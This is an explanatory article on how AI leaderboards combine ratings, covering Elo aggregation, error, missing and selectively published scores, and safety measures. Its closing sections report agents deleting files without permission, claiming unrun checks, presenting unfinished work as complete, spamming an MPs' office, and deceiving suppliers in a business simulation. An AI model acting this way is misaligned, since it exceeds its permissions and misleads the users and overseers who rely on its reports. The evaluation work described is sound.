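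A model's rating also depends on which other models it is compared with. *Thinking in Depth* compares four versions of its own model, rated from 822 to 1116, and warns against comparing these ratings with those on the full leaderboard. The four ratings average exactly 1000, whereas on TabArena 1000 is the rating of a random forest.

#### What is lost when only the winner counts

A match records only which model won, not the margin. If model A beats model B by 0.1 percentage points on seven benchmarks and loses by 30 points on three others, A wins seven of the ten matches, even though most readers would prefer B.

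| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| One match per benchmark | A leads by 147 Elo points |
| One match per benchmark, with gaps below 1 point as draws | B leads by 108 Elo points |
| One match per question | B leads by 31 Elo points |
| Average score | B leads by 8.9 percentage points |

This is less of a problem with human votes. If two models are almost equally good, voters split nearly evenly, so the share of wins reflects the size of the difference. Comparing benchmark scores gives the same winner every time, however small the lead.

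Hudson recognizes this problem and suggests counting near-ties as draws, but says that the right threshold varies by benchmark and that the system doesn't have one yet. Dekoninck and colleagues compare models question by question, which requires no threshold. If only one model is right, it wins the question; otherwise the two draw. A 30-percentage-point lead in accuracy then gives a 65% score and a gap of 108 rating points, while a 0.1-percentage-point lead becomes a gap of about a third of a rating point.

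This method can still understate the gap between models on easy benchmarks. If one model scores 99% and another 90%, they draw on most questions and their ratings differ by only 31 points, although the weaker model makes ten times as many mistakes. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore stretch the benchmark win rates by the amount that best matches human votes.

Ignoring margins also favors models that are never far from the top. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) added imaginary competitors to TabArena's 27 models. One that finished sixth on every dataset could rank first overall, because sixth place means beating 22 of 27 rivals every time. Another finished first on more than half of the datasets and last on the rest, but it missed the top ten on Elo and on three of the other four scores they tested.

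Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. Tschalzev and colleagues agree that such scores are useful for finding a reliable default. For someone who can try several models and keep the best, they propose counting the datasets on which a model is clearly better than every other. Nine of the 27 models had at least one such dataset, but RealMLP, which led the leaderboard when TabArena first appeared, had none.

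### Which methods meet the two requirements

The table compares the methods on scale calibration and consistency under regrouping.

| Method | Scale calibration | Consistency under regrouping |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | Only if every model is equally good on all dimensions | Yes, if the number of meetings for each pair carries over |
| Frick and colleagues' rule | Only if every model is equally good on all dimensions | Yes, with the same pairings throughout |
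| Polyrating's base rating | Yes, with ample votes and one task per vote | Yes for averages of the task ratings, no if merging tasks means refitting |
| Sum of parts | No | Yes |
| Hudson's averages | Yes | Only if each type of work keeps its total weight |

A pooled fit fails calibration because uneven models affect the ratings of even ones. The Generalist leads the third model by 200 points on both dimensions, but by only 180 in the pooled fit when all three models meet equally often. If the third model is anchored at 1350, the Generalist gets 1530 instead of 1550.

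It succeeds at regrouping too, though the reason is less obvious. A Bradley-Terry fit depends only on how often each pair met and how many times each model won, and it always reproduces each model's total wins. With each category's ratings and the number of times each pair met in it, a reader can therefore recover every model's wins, add them up across categories, and fit the overall ratings exactly. The reader can't do this with only the total number of votes in each category.

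Adding the ratings of a system's parts fails calibration because three parts rated 100 each give the system a rating of 300 rather than 100. Hudson's averages pass, since a model that scores 60 on every type of work gets 60. But the type of work "Analyzing Data or Information" belongs to seven of the 38 banking activities, so averaging the activities' scores would count it several times. Hudson avoids this repetition by calculating the global score directly from the types of work.

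Pooling also breaks the rule that adding the same number to all of a model's ratings should add that number to its combined rating. With equal votes, raising both of the Specialist's ratings by 100 points moves it from 37 points behind the Generalist to 37 points ahead, a gain of only 73 points.

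## Uncertainty, missing ratings and selective testing

The calculations so far mostly assume that ratings are exact and complete. In practice, ratings have margins of error, some models have no rating on some dimensions, and developers sometimes choose which results become public. How each problem affects the combined rating depends on the rule used to calculate it.

### Carrying error into the combined rating

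A small error in one rating changes the combined rating by that error times the dimension's effective weight, g. If the errors on different dimensions are independent and have standard errors s_i, the delta method gives

standard error of C ≈ √( Σ g_i² · s_i² )

Suppose the Specialist's ratings have standard errors of 5 points on the first dimension and 20 on the second, which could happen if the first had sixteen times as many votes. The mean of strengths gives the two ratings effective weights of 91% and 9%, while the mean of ratings gives them 50% each.

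- Mean of strengths: √((0.91 × 5)² + (0.09 × 20)²) = 4.9
- Mean of ratings: √((0.5 × 5)² + (0.5 × 20)²) = 10.3

Both figures come from the same votes, so the smaller one doesn't reflect better evidence. The Specialist's weak dimension has little effect on the mean of strengths, so the uncertainty in that rating has little effect too. If the standard errors were swapped, the combined error would be 18.2 under the mean of strengths and still 10.3 under the mean of ratings.

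If the same vote counts in two categories, the errors in those categories are not independent. On Arena, this can happen with a vote on a request for a Python script. Each pair of dimensions then adds 2 · g_i · g_j · ρ · s_i · s_j under the square root, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.5, the two combined errors rise to 5.7 and 11.5.

The formula covers only the error from a limited number of votes. It leaves out uncertainty about each dimension's zero point, which matters under the mean of strengths. It also leaves out errors that all the votes share. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) gives an example from Arena-Hard, a benchmark where an AI judge compares answers. Gemini 2.5 had a win rate of 79% with one judge and 49% with another, although the margins of error were only 2 to 2.5 points.

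### Why noise raises the mean of strengths

Random errors also push the mean of strengths upward on average, because overestimating a rating by 50 points adds more strength than underestimating it by 50 removes. Suppose each of the Generalist's two ratings is equally likely to come out 50 points too high or too low. The combined rating is 1600 if both are high, 1500 if both are low, and 1557 if one is high and the other low. The average over the four equally likely combinations is about 1553.5, although the true value is 1550.

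The general formula comes from the curvature of C. The slope of C with respect to R_i is g_i, and g_i itself grows at the rate (ln 10/400) · g_i(1 − g_i) as R_i rises. Half of this curvature times the variance of each error gives

bias ≈ (ln 10/800) · Σ g_i(1 − g_i) · s_i² ≈ 0.00288 · Σ g_i(1 − g_i) · s_i²

For two equal ratings with standard errors of 50, the bias is 3.6 points. For the Specialist, it is only 1.2 points because one dimension dominates its score. The mean of ratings has no such bias, and a rule with a negative p biases the score downward.

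This bias is mainly a problem for new models and small categories, which have few votes. Against evenly matched opponents, a rating based on n votes has a standard error of roughly 347/√n, ignoring ties. About 50 votes give a standard error of 50, while 1,200 votes give one of 10 and reduce the Generalist's bias to 0.14 points. A builder can subtract the estimated bias or wait for more votes.

### Bootstrapping and rank spread

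Bootstrapping can account for all of these sampling effects without a formula. For a single set of ratings, Scale AI draws a random sample of votes, with replacement, as large as the original data. It refits the ratings, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times, and uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

For a combined rating, the builder should resample all the dimensions together:

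1. Draw a new sample of votes, and count each drawn vote in every category it belongs to.
2. Refit the ratings on each dimension and repeat any adjustment to the anchors.
3. Combine the ratings and rank the models.
4. Record the combined ratings, the ranks and the gap between each pair of models.

Resampling all dimensions together keeps the correlation between overlapping categories, which resampling each dimension separately would lose. The difference between the average bootstrap result and the original combined rating also estimates the upward bias.

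Bootstrapping requires repeated refitting, which takes a lot of computing on a large leaderboard. In July 2025, Arena replaced it with a direct formula that gave nearly identical intervals. At the same time, Arena began giving less weight to votes on frequently sampled models. This change widened the intervals and produced more ties.

Arena calculates its rank spread from these intervals. A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose lower limit is above its upper limit. Its worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above its lower limit. Here is the same calculation for ratings combined by taking their mean. It uses standard errors of 5 and 20 for both models in the running example and an invented third model between them.

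| Model | Combined rating | 95% interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 1550 | 1530 to 1570 | 1 to 2 |
| Third model | 1525 | 1515 to 1535 | 1 to 3 |
| Specialist | 1500 | 1480 to 1520 | 2 to 3 |

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that definition the Generalist and the Specialist are tied, because both could be second, even though their intervals don't overlap. The 50-point gap between them is 3.4 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rank spread is a cautious summary of a whole table. For comparing two particular models, the share of bootstrap rounds in which one leads the other is a better measure.

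### Missing dimensions

A model may have no rating on a dimension because it can't process images, it is too new, or its developer never submitted it for that test. The simplest response is to drop the missing dimension and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. If the Specialist's second rating is missing, its combined rating rises to 1700, a gain of 200 points under the mean of ratings and 104 under the mean of strengths.

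If a combining rule is calibrated and consistent under regrouping, dropping a dimension gives the same result as assuming the missing rating equals the combined rating on the others. This assumption favors specialist models, and it lets developers raise a model's score by leaving out its weakest results.

Under the mean of ratings, leaving out a low rating raises the score by w times the gap between that rating and the average of the rest, where w is the dimension's share of the weight. This gain has no upper limit. Under the mean of strengths, the gain can't exceed 400 × log10(1/(1 − w)), which is about 120 points for a dimension with half the weight and 18 for one with a tenth.

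The table shows what the Specialist would get if the builder filled the gap in different ways. The assumed values are invented, apart from the true rating of 1300.

| Treatment of the second rating | Assumed value | Mean of ratings | Mean of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rating | 1300 | 1500 | 1596 |
| Drop it and rescale the weights | 1700 | 1700 | 1700 |
| Penalty: lowest rating of any model | 1200 | 1450 | 1589 |
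| Average rating of all models | 1500 | 1600 | 1627 |
| Prediction from the first rating | 1600 | 1650 | 1657 |

**Exclusion** leaves models with missing results out of the ranking. Kearns dropped 181 of 4,576 models because their results were incomplete, after finding no sign that the gaps were related to size, release date or overall performance. That check matters because excluding models is much less safe if the missing results would have been unusually bad. Exclusion also keeps new models off the list for longer.

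**A penalty** removes the incentive to hide results. If the assumed value is the lowest rating of any model, the true rating can't be worse, so a developer never loses by having a model tested. But a model that lacks a rating for innocent reasons looks as if it had failed. The penalty is also weak under the mean of strengths when a model is strong elsewhere. The Specialist, for example, scores only 7 points below its true score.

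**Imputation** predicts missing values from the available data. Polyrating does something similar when it uses votes from other tasks. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) tested 18 models on 61,498 prompts and was missing 4.29% of the results, mostly because some models had become unavailable. It filled most gaps with a predictor trained on the observed scores. For models held out of that training, it used each model's own average score, which is equivalent to dropping the missing items and rescaling.

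The builder should include the prediction's error in the uncertainty of the combined rating. If the prediction of 1600 has a standard error of 100 points, that alone contributes an error of 50 points to the mean of ratings and about 36 to the mean of strengths. The standard error may be too small for a specialist model, because the prediction assumes that the model's skills are related in the same way as other models' skills. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark scores, aims only to show roughly where a model would score. It warns that scores from developers may be too favorable and that different testing software can shift a score by more than 5 points.

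**A coverage minimum** requires each model to have enough results before it gets a score. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* applies minimums to both models and benchmarks. Removing a benchmark can leave a model with too few scores, and removing that model can leave another benchmark with too few, so the process repeats until all that remain meet the minimums. For a combined rating, the minimum should be a share of the total weight instead of a number of dimensions. A minimum of 80% still lets a model omit a dimension with a fifth of the weight. If the model's rating on that dimension is 400 points below its others, omitting it raises a weighted mean of the ratings by 80 points.

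However missing ratings are handled, the builder can recompute the ranking using only tests that every model completed. *SlopBench* (2026), which measures repetitive writing by AI models, averages the available results without penalizing models for missing ones. Only 1.15% of the outputs were missing, but the gaps were concentrated, and GPT-5.6 Luna had no results for six of the 27 workplace-chat scenarios. When *SlopBench* used only scenarios that all 18 models had completed, seven models in the middle of the table changed rank, though each stayed within its published rank interval.

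### Filling a gap with AI judges

Kargi and Salinas use an AI judge, rather than ratings on other dimensions, to estimate the rating that human voters would have given a new model. The judge compares the new model's answers with those of models that already have human ratings, and they base the estimate on its verdicts.

Kargi and Salinas tested eight judges on 55 models from Arena, with about 25,000 comparisons per judge. Each judge scored every answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including factuality and clarity, then scored it again with the order of the answers reversed. When Kargi and Salinas counted each comparison only as a win, loss or tie, the judges ranked the models well but exaggerated the gaps between them. Strong models were rated too high and weak ones too low, with an average error of 45.9 Elo points.

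A narrow preference and an overwhelming one had counted the same. Kargi and Salinas therefore turned the score difference d into a probability,

P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

and used these probabilities in the Bradley-Terry fit. They chose β to match human votes that didn't involve the model under test. With β = 0.5, a difference of 1 point counts as a 62% chance of winning and a difference of 4 as 88%. The average error fell to 17.9 points, ranging from 13.6 for the best judge to 24.5 for the worst, while the order of the models hardly changed.

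They also calculated intervals by a method called conformal prediction. It divides each past model's error by the bootstrap standard error of its estimate, and finds a multiplier q large enough to cover about 90% of these ratios. The interval for a new model is then

estimate ± q × standard error

Repeated tests used 27 models to set q and 28 to check it. The typical interval was 74 to 143 points wide, depending on the judge, compared with 132 to 261 points with simple wins and losses. The new intervals contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time.

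If the errors are roughly normal, a 90% interval 78 points wide implies a standard error of about 24. When the dimension has half the weight in a mean of ratings, this adds an error of 12 points to the combined score, far less than the 200-point error from dropping the Specialist's second rating. But the method needs human ratings for other models on the same dimension. Its coverage guarantee holds only on average over models, and only if new models resemble the old ones. The method also doesn't remove judges' preference for models from their own family.

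### Selective testing

Some ratings are missing because a developer saw the result and didn't publish it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena (now Arena) in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They combined records of about 2 million comparisons among 243 models from 42 providers. To find private models, they also collected 5,864 comparisons from January to March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them.

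A developer could test several variants of a model and publish only the best one. "The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4, plus 16 more on the vision leaderboard. Google had tested 10 and Amazon 7. These counts are approximate because models don't always identify themselves correctly.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The size of the advantage in their simulation is less clear, because a summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

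#### Arena's response

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It put the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and argued that this fades as new votes arrive. It also noted that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. A supporting document, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguished chance from real differences between variants, and argued that helping developers find their best model is part of what a benchmark is for.

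A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for the effect of chance alone. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 independent, equally uncertain scores is on average 2.25 standard errors above the true value, or about 14 points. The overlapping margins show that chance could explain the 17-point gap, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from chance.

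Variants may also differ in their true ratings. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each score has a standard error of 10. The best of 27 scores would then be about 45 points above the variants' average, with about 36 of those points due to a better model and 9 due to luck. Fresh votes remove the luck, but they can't show whether the winning variant is better in general or only suits Arena's voters.

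In an April 2025 statement quoted by Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clear that the experimental Llama 4 model it entered was customized for human preference. Arena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry. Willison later criticized Arena's reply to the paper for ignoring the unpublished scores, which would help people judge how well developers are doing.

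Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on Arena's data. Raising its share of the training mix from 0 to 70% increased a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard has only 500 questions and no human votes, so the result doesn't establish a gain on Arena itself. Still, it suggests that a developer can raise one component of a combined rating without improving the others.

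#### What has changed since

In May 2025, LMArena introduced a "provisional" label for models whose developers had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The label stayed until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena also promised a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, while 47 were officially listed as retired. In September 2025, it renamed the label "preliminary" and extended it to every model that it had tested anonymously before release.

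By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required developers who offered a model on Arena before its public release to confirm in writing that the released version would be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Singh and colleagues mainly recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting how many variants a developer can test, for example to three at a time. Arena has adopted neither recommendation. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows multiple variants within the system's capacity and says their results are shared privately. In its May 2025 policy, Arena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but it now promises only a fraction of the platform's data.

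#### The effect on a combined rating

Publishing only the highest of several scores on one dimension inflates the combined rating in proportion to that dimension's effective weight. Suppose a developer tests 27 identical copies of the Specialist and publishes the highest rating on one dimension, where each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 scores is on average about two standard errors too high, so the published rating would be about 20 points too high. The table shows how much this inflates the combined rating.

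| What the developer publishes | Mean of ratings | Mean of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| The copy with the best first rating | 10 | 18 |
| The copy with the best second rating | 10 | 2 |
| The copy with the best combined rating | 14 | 18 |
| The best rating on each dimension, from different copies | 20 | 20 |

Averaging across dimensions reduces the inflation from selective testing only if all the ratings come from the same version of the model. Whoever combines the ratings should therefore check that they all belong to the same released version. If any rating is preliminary, the combined rating should be labeled preliminary too. The cleanest remedy is to leave out votes cast before the release, since mixing 3,000 of them with 3,000 votes cast afterward removes only half of the bias.

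## Whether safety and accuracy belong in the same number

Most combined ratings allow compensation, meaning that a high score on one dimension can offset a low score on another. This does little harm with coding and writing, because a user can choose a different model for writing. Safety and factual accuracy are harder to separate, because someone who uses a model for coding is also exposed to its tendency to invent facts or delete files.

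Suppose the Specialist's first rating is for coding and its second is for safety, and the safety rating falls from 1300 to 1000. Its expected score against the Generalist on safety drops from 19% to 4%. The effect on its combined rating depends on the rule for combining the ratings.

| Rule | Before | After | Drop | Coding gain that cancels the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of strengths | 1596 | 1583 | 13 | 14 |
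| Mean of ratings | 1500 | 1350 | 150 | 300 |
| p = −1 | 1404 | 1117 | 287 | No gain is enough |
| Minimum | 1300 | 1000 | 300 | No gain is enough |

Under the mean of strengths, the Specialist still ranks above the Generalist, which has 1550. The Generalist moves ahead only if safety has more than 59% of the weight, and this threshold stays above 58% however unsafe the Specialist becomes. Under the mean of ratings, a safety weight of 22% is enough to put the Generalist ahead.

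The designer of a combined score can include safety or accuracy as a weighted part of the total, use it to adjust another rating, require a minimum score before ranking a model, or publish it separately.

### Merging with a weight

Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, in its Intelligence Index and groups it with a reasoning test under general ability. The test also produces a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put this rate at 54% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The model's total score on the index was one point below that of GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive model. A reader who looks only at the total can't tell how often GPT-6.1 Sol guesses.

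Within a safety score, a high result can also offset a low one. An index in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* lists scores of 59, 100 and 68 for GPT-5.5 and an overall score of 76, which matches their plain average. The overall score is a B, although 59 alone would be a C.

HiveTrace, which ranks filters for harmful requests, takes the geometric mean of its groups of tests, so high scores make up less for a low one. Scores of 90, 90 and 10 give 43, while the arithmetic mean would be 63. The effect is much smaller when no score is close to zero. GPT-5.5, for example, would get 74 instead of 76 and keep its B. With Elo strengths, the geometric mean doesn't limit compensation in this way, because it is equivalent to averaging the ratings, and a point gained on coding still offsets a point lost on safety.

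### Adjusting preference ratings for accuracy

In July 2026, Arena added an option that adjusts its text and search ratings for factual accuracy. Voters may prefer a confident answer without noticing that it is wrong, so Arena checks the answers in a random sample of comparisons:

1. It extracts the claims that someone could verify on the web. A statement about a president's age qualifies, but an opinion about the president's performance doesn't.
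2. Search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena corrects these estimates using a set of claims with known answers.
3. Arena averages the probabilities for each answer and converts the difference into a partial win.
4. It fits one set of Bradley-Terry ratings to the human votes and the factuality results together.

If the two averages are t_A and t_B, the first answer's factuality result is

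f = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t_A − t_B)/τ))

Arena chooses τ so that these results vary as much as the human votes do. With an invented τ of 0.1, averages of 95% and 85% would count as 73% of a win for the more accurate answer. The ratings then minimize

(1 − w) · L_votes + w · L_facts + a small penalty on large ratings

Each L measures how badly the ratings fit one kind of result, and w is 25%. Both kinds of result come from comparisons of the same answers, so Arena doesn't need to align the zero points of two separate scales.

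An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful answer on factuality and beats a false one. If neither answer makes a checkable claim, the comparison counts only as a human vote. A model could therefore protect its factuality score by avoiding checkable claims, but it would lose human votes.

Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text comparisons and 40,000 search comparisons. About 87% of the claims in the text comparisons and 89% in the search comparisons were true. Preference and accuracy had only a weak positive correlation, and most of the voters' favorite models lost points as w increased. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models gained or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level.

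According to Arena, a weight of 25% makes it essentially impossible for an inaccurate model to reach the top. That is plausible when the leading models are close together, but a large enough lead in votes can still make up for poor factuality. In a fit with only two models, where each L is an average over its own comparisons, the combined win rate is 75% of the share of votes plus 25% of the average factuality result. A model with an 18-point lead in votes falls behind if its factuality result is below 42%. A model that wins more than two-thirds of the votes, a lead of about 120 points, stays ahead even if it loses every factuality comparison outright.

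The adjustment is off by default, and users can't change the 25% weight. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defends a weight well below 100% on the grounds that the checking is very pedantic. Most people would rather have a long, helpful answer that is 90% true than a nearly empty one that is entirely true, except when the stakes are extremely high. The stakes might be that high in a hospital or a court, so a fixed 25% won't suit every reader.

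### Requiring a pass mark

With a pass mark, the builder ranks only models that reach a minimum on safety. If the minimum is 1200, the Specialist qualifies with 1300 but not with 1000, and no improvement in coding can make up for the lower score. Unless safety also has a weight in the total, scoring above the minimum doesn't affect the ranking, so developers have little reason to do more than pass.

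A pass mark is discontinuous, so one point can decide whether a model appears at all. A model whose true rating is exactly 1200 has an even chance of passing. To reduce the risk of admitting unsafe models, the builder can require the lower end of the 95% interval to reach 1200. A rating with a standard error of 10 points must then be at least 1220, and one with a standard error of 50 must be at least 1298. This test also excludes some safe models that have few votes.

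An Elo rating is also a poor basis for a safety standard, because the same models would pass even if every model became less safe by the same amount. A failure rate on a fixed set of tests doesn't have this problem.

Arena's agent safety leaderboard, released as a preview in December 2026, reports failure rates. 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the test. Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models in an offline environment. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, 8.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash, so a 10% limit would admit the first two and exclude the third.

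The builder also has to decide what counts as a failure. In five attempts per request, MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If its chance of complying had been the same for every request, the figure would have been about 95%, so its failures must be concentrated on certain requests. For someone worried about a persistent attacker, the rate over five attempts is more relevant than the rate per run. In 29.5% of cases, the models had already taken some action before they refused, so a test that checks only the final answer would miss part of the problem.

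Pass marks have to apply to each rating before the ratings are merged. If a builder averages resistance to fraud with resistance to cyberattacks and sets a minimum only for the average, a good result on one can hide a bad result on the other.

### Publishing safety separately

Arena introduced its Alignment Index on October 8, 2026, as a new leaderboard rather than adjusting an existing one. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists the index's three signals as unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. The first version compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. Arena found that newer generations of models did better, but that even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had not.

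The four signals that Arena lists for its Coding Index don't include any of the three in its Alignment Index. Better code therefore can't offset unauthorized actions in the Alignment Index, but a model that behaves badly can still top the Coding Index. If Arena averages the three alignment signals, as it did with the five signals on its first agent leaderboard, a good score on one could also offset a bad score on another.

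Another reason to keep the measurements apart is that a score based on users' reactions can reward behavior that an alignment score is meant to penalize. When Arena launched that leaderboard, it noted that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice may praise the result.

A capable agent can also be unreliable. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* compares how often an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts with how often it succeeds every time, and finds a substantial gap for all the models. An agent that succeeds in 80% of independent attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in five, but has only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times.

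#### Different meanings of safety

Grok 4.7, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were among the highest scorers when Arena launched the Alignment Index. Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 behaved badly in other tests.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, asked agents to get a £350 train refund after the deadline for claims had passed. *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 spammed an MPs' office 50 times. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), models ran a simulated vending machine business for a year to make as much money as possible. All three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol earned the most, an average of $14,428, so ranking the three by profit alone would put it first.

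A model that misbehaves in the Vals AI or Andon Labs tests can still score well on the Alignment Index. Arena looks for three kinds of misconduct in sessions where people bring their own work, and most ordinary requests can be completed honestly. Vals AI, by contrast, set agents a goal they couldn't reach honestly, and Andon Labs gave agents a reason to cheat their suppliers.

Two kinds of safety can even conflict. The Alignment Index penalizes agents for going beyond what the user wants, while Arena's agent safety leaderboard penalizes them for doing what the user wants if the request is dangerous. A model that always obeyed could do well on the first and poorly on the second. The two sets of results can't yet be compared across the whole market because the December preview left out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

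Researchers divide up misconduct in different ways. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores 44 cases separately for overreach and deception, and 25 involve both. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests 37 behaviors in long conversations that put the model under pressure. Anyone who publishes a single safety rating has already chosen which behaviors can offset bad results on others.

### The case against a single number

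Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023) proposed the Multi-Elo Rating System, an early attempt to avoid merging different qualities into one score. When judges compared answers with deliberate flaws, they rated those with factual errors more favorably than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji therefore had them compare accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, with an Elo rating for each. This made AI judges noticeably better at penalizing factual errors, but didn't significantly improve the judgments of crowdsourced workers. Separate ratings show how a model does on each quality, but their reliability depends on how well the judges can assess that quality.

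A single score can also hide disagreement among users. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models. Suppose 60% of users rank them a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Every pairwise vote splits 60 to 40, so a Bradley-Terry fit follows the majority's order. Anyone in the minority who tries the top three models gets their three least favorite. The same pairwise results can come from a different population in which everyone's favorite is in the top three, so readers can't tell from the pairwise totals whether the ranking ignores a large group.

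Haghtalab and colleagues propose a requirement called local stability. For every k, and every model x outside the top k,

share of users who prefer x to all of the top k ≤ 1/k

In the example, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which exceeds the one-third limit. Moving f up to third place solves the problem.

Their algorithm chooses the top models in rounds. Each round finds a group of models that represents many of the users who are still unsatisfied, then sets aside the users it has satisfied. The groups get smaller each round. To produce a ranking, one version joins the groups chosen for the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and another adds one model at a time.

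The mathematical guarantee is weak for short leaderboards. It limits the share of users who prefer an outside model to about 16/k for a single group of k models, and to about 64/k for a ranking built from groups that double in size. With 20 models, 64/k is always above 100%, so the second limit has no effect.

The simulations are more encouraging. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading models from LMArena's data and created artificial users whose preferences clustered around the rankings in the 20 largest prompt categories. When users within each cluster agreed closely, the Bradley-Terry ranking broke the requirement for the top four and the top five. When they disagreed moderately, it broke it only for the top five. Both versions of the new method met the requirement at every list length and level of disagreement.

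Real users may not form such clear groups, since the same person can ask about code one day and poetry the next. The method also needs several votes from each user and has to choose which models to show them next, so a builder can't apply it to a finished set of votes. A high rank also doesn't imply broad support. In the example, f is third although 60% of users like it least. Local stability protects large groups of users but doesn't protect other people from harm, so if a quarter of users want a model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, the rule may put one near the top.

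### The case for a single number

Many buyers have to choose one model. A company that licenses one assistant for all its staff can't separately buy the best model for coding, the most accurate one for writing and the safest one for agentic tasks, so it has to decide, with or without a leaderboard, how much of one quality to give up for another.

If the builder doesn't publish a total, someone else probably will. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, publishes overall ratings alongside results from separate benchmarks. It ranks GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting sixth of 1,064 models, with a single "ELO" of 2054. Readers can also add up a row of ratings without realizing it, which gives every dimension equal weight and lets a high coding rating fully offset a low safety rating. People can at least examine and dispute the weights and formula of a published total.

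Choosing a single model doesn't require putting every dimension into one score. A hospital could exclude models that invent too many facts or mishandle patients' records, then rank the rest by the quality of their work. Its staff would still get one recommendation, and good writing couldn't make up for leaking records.
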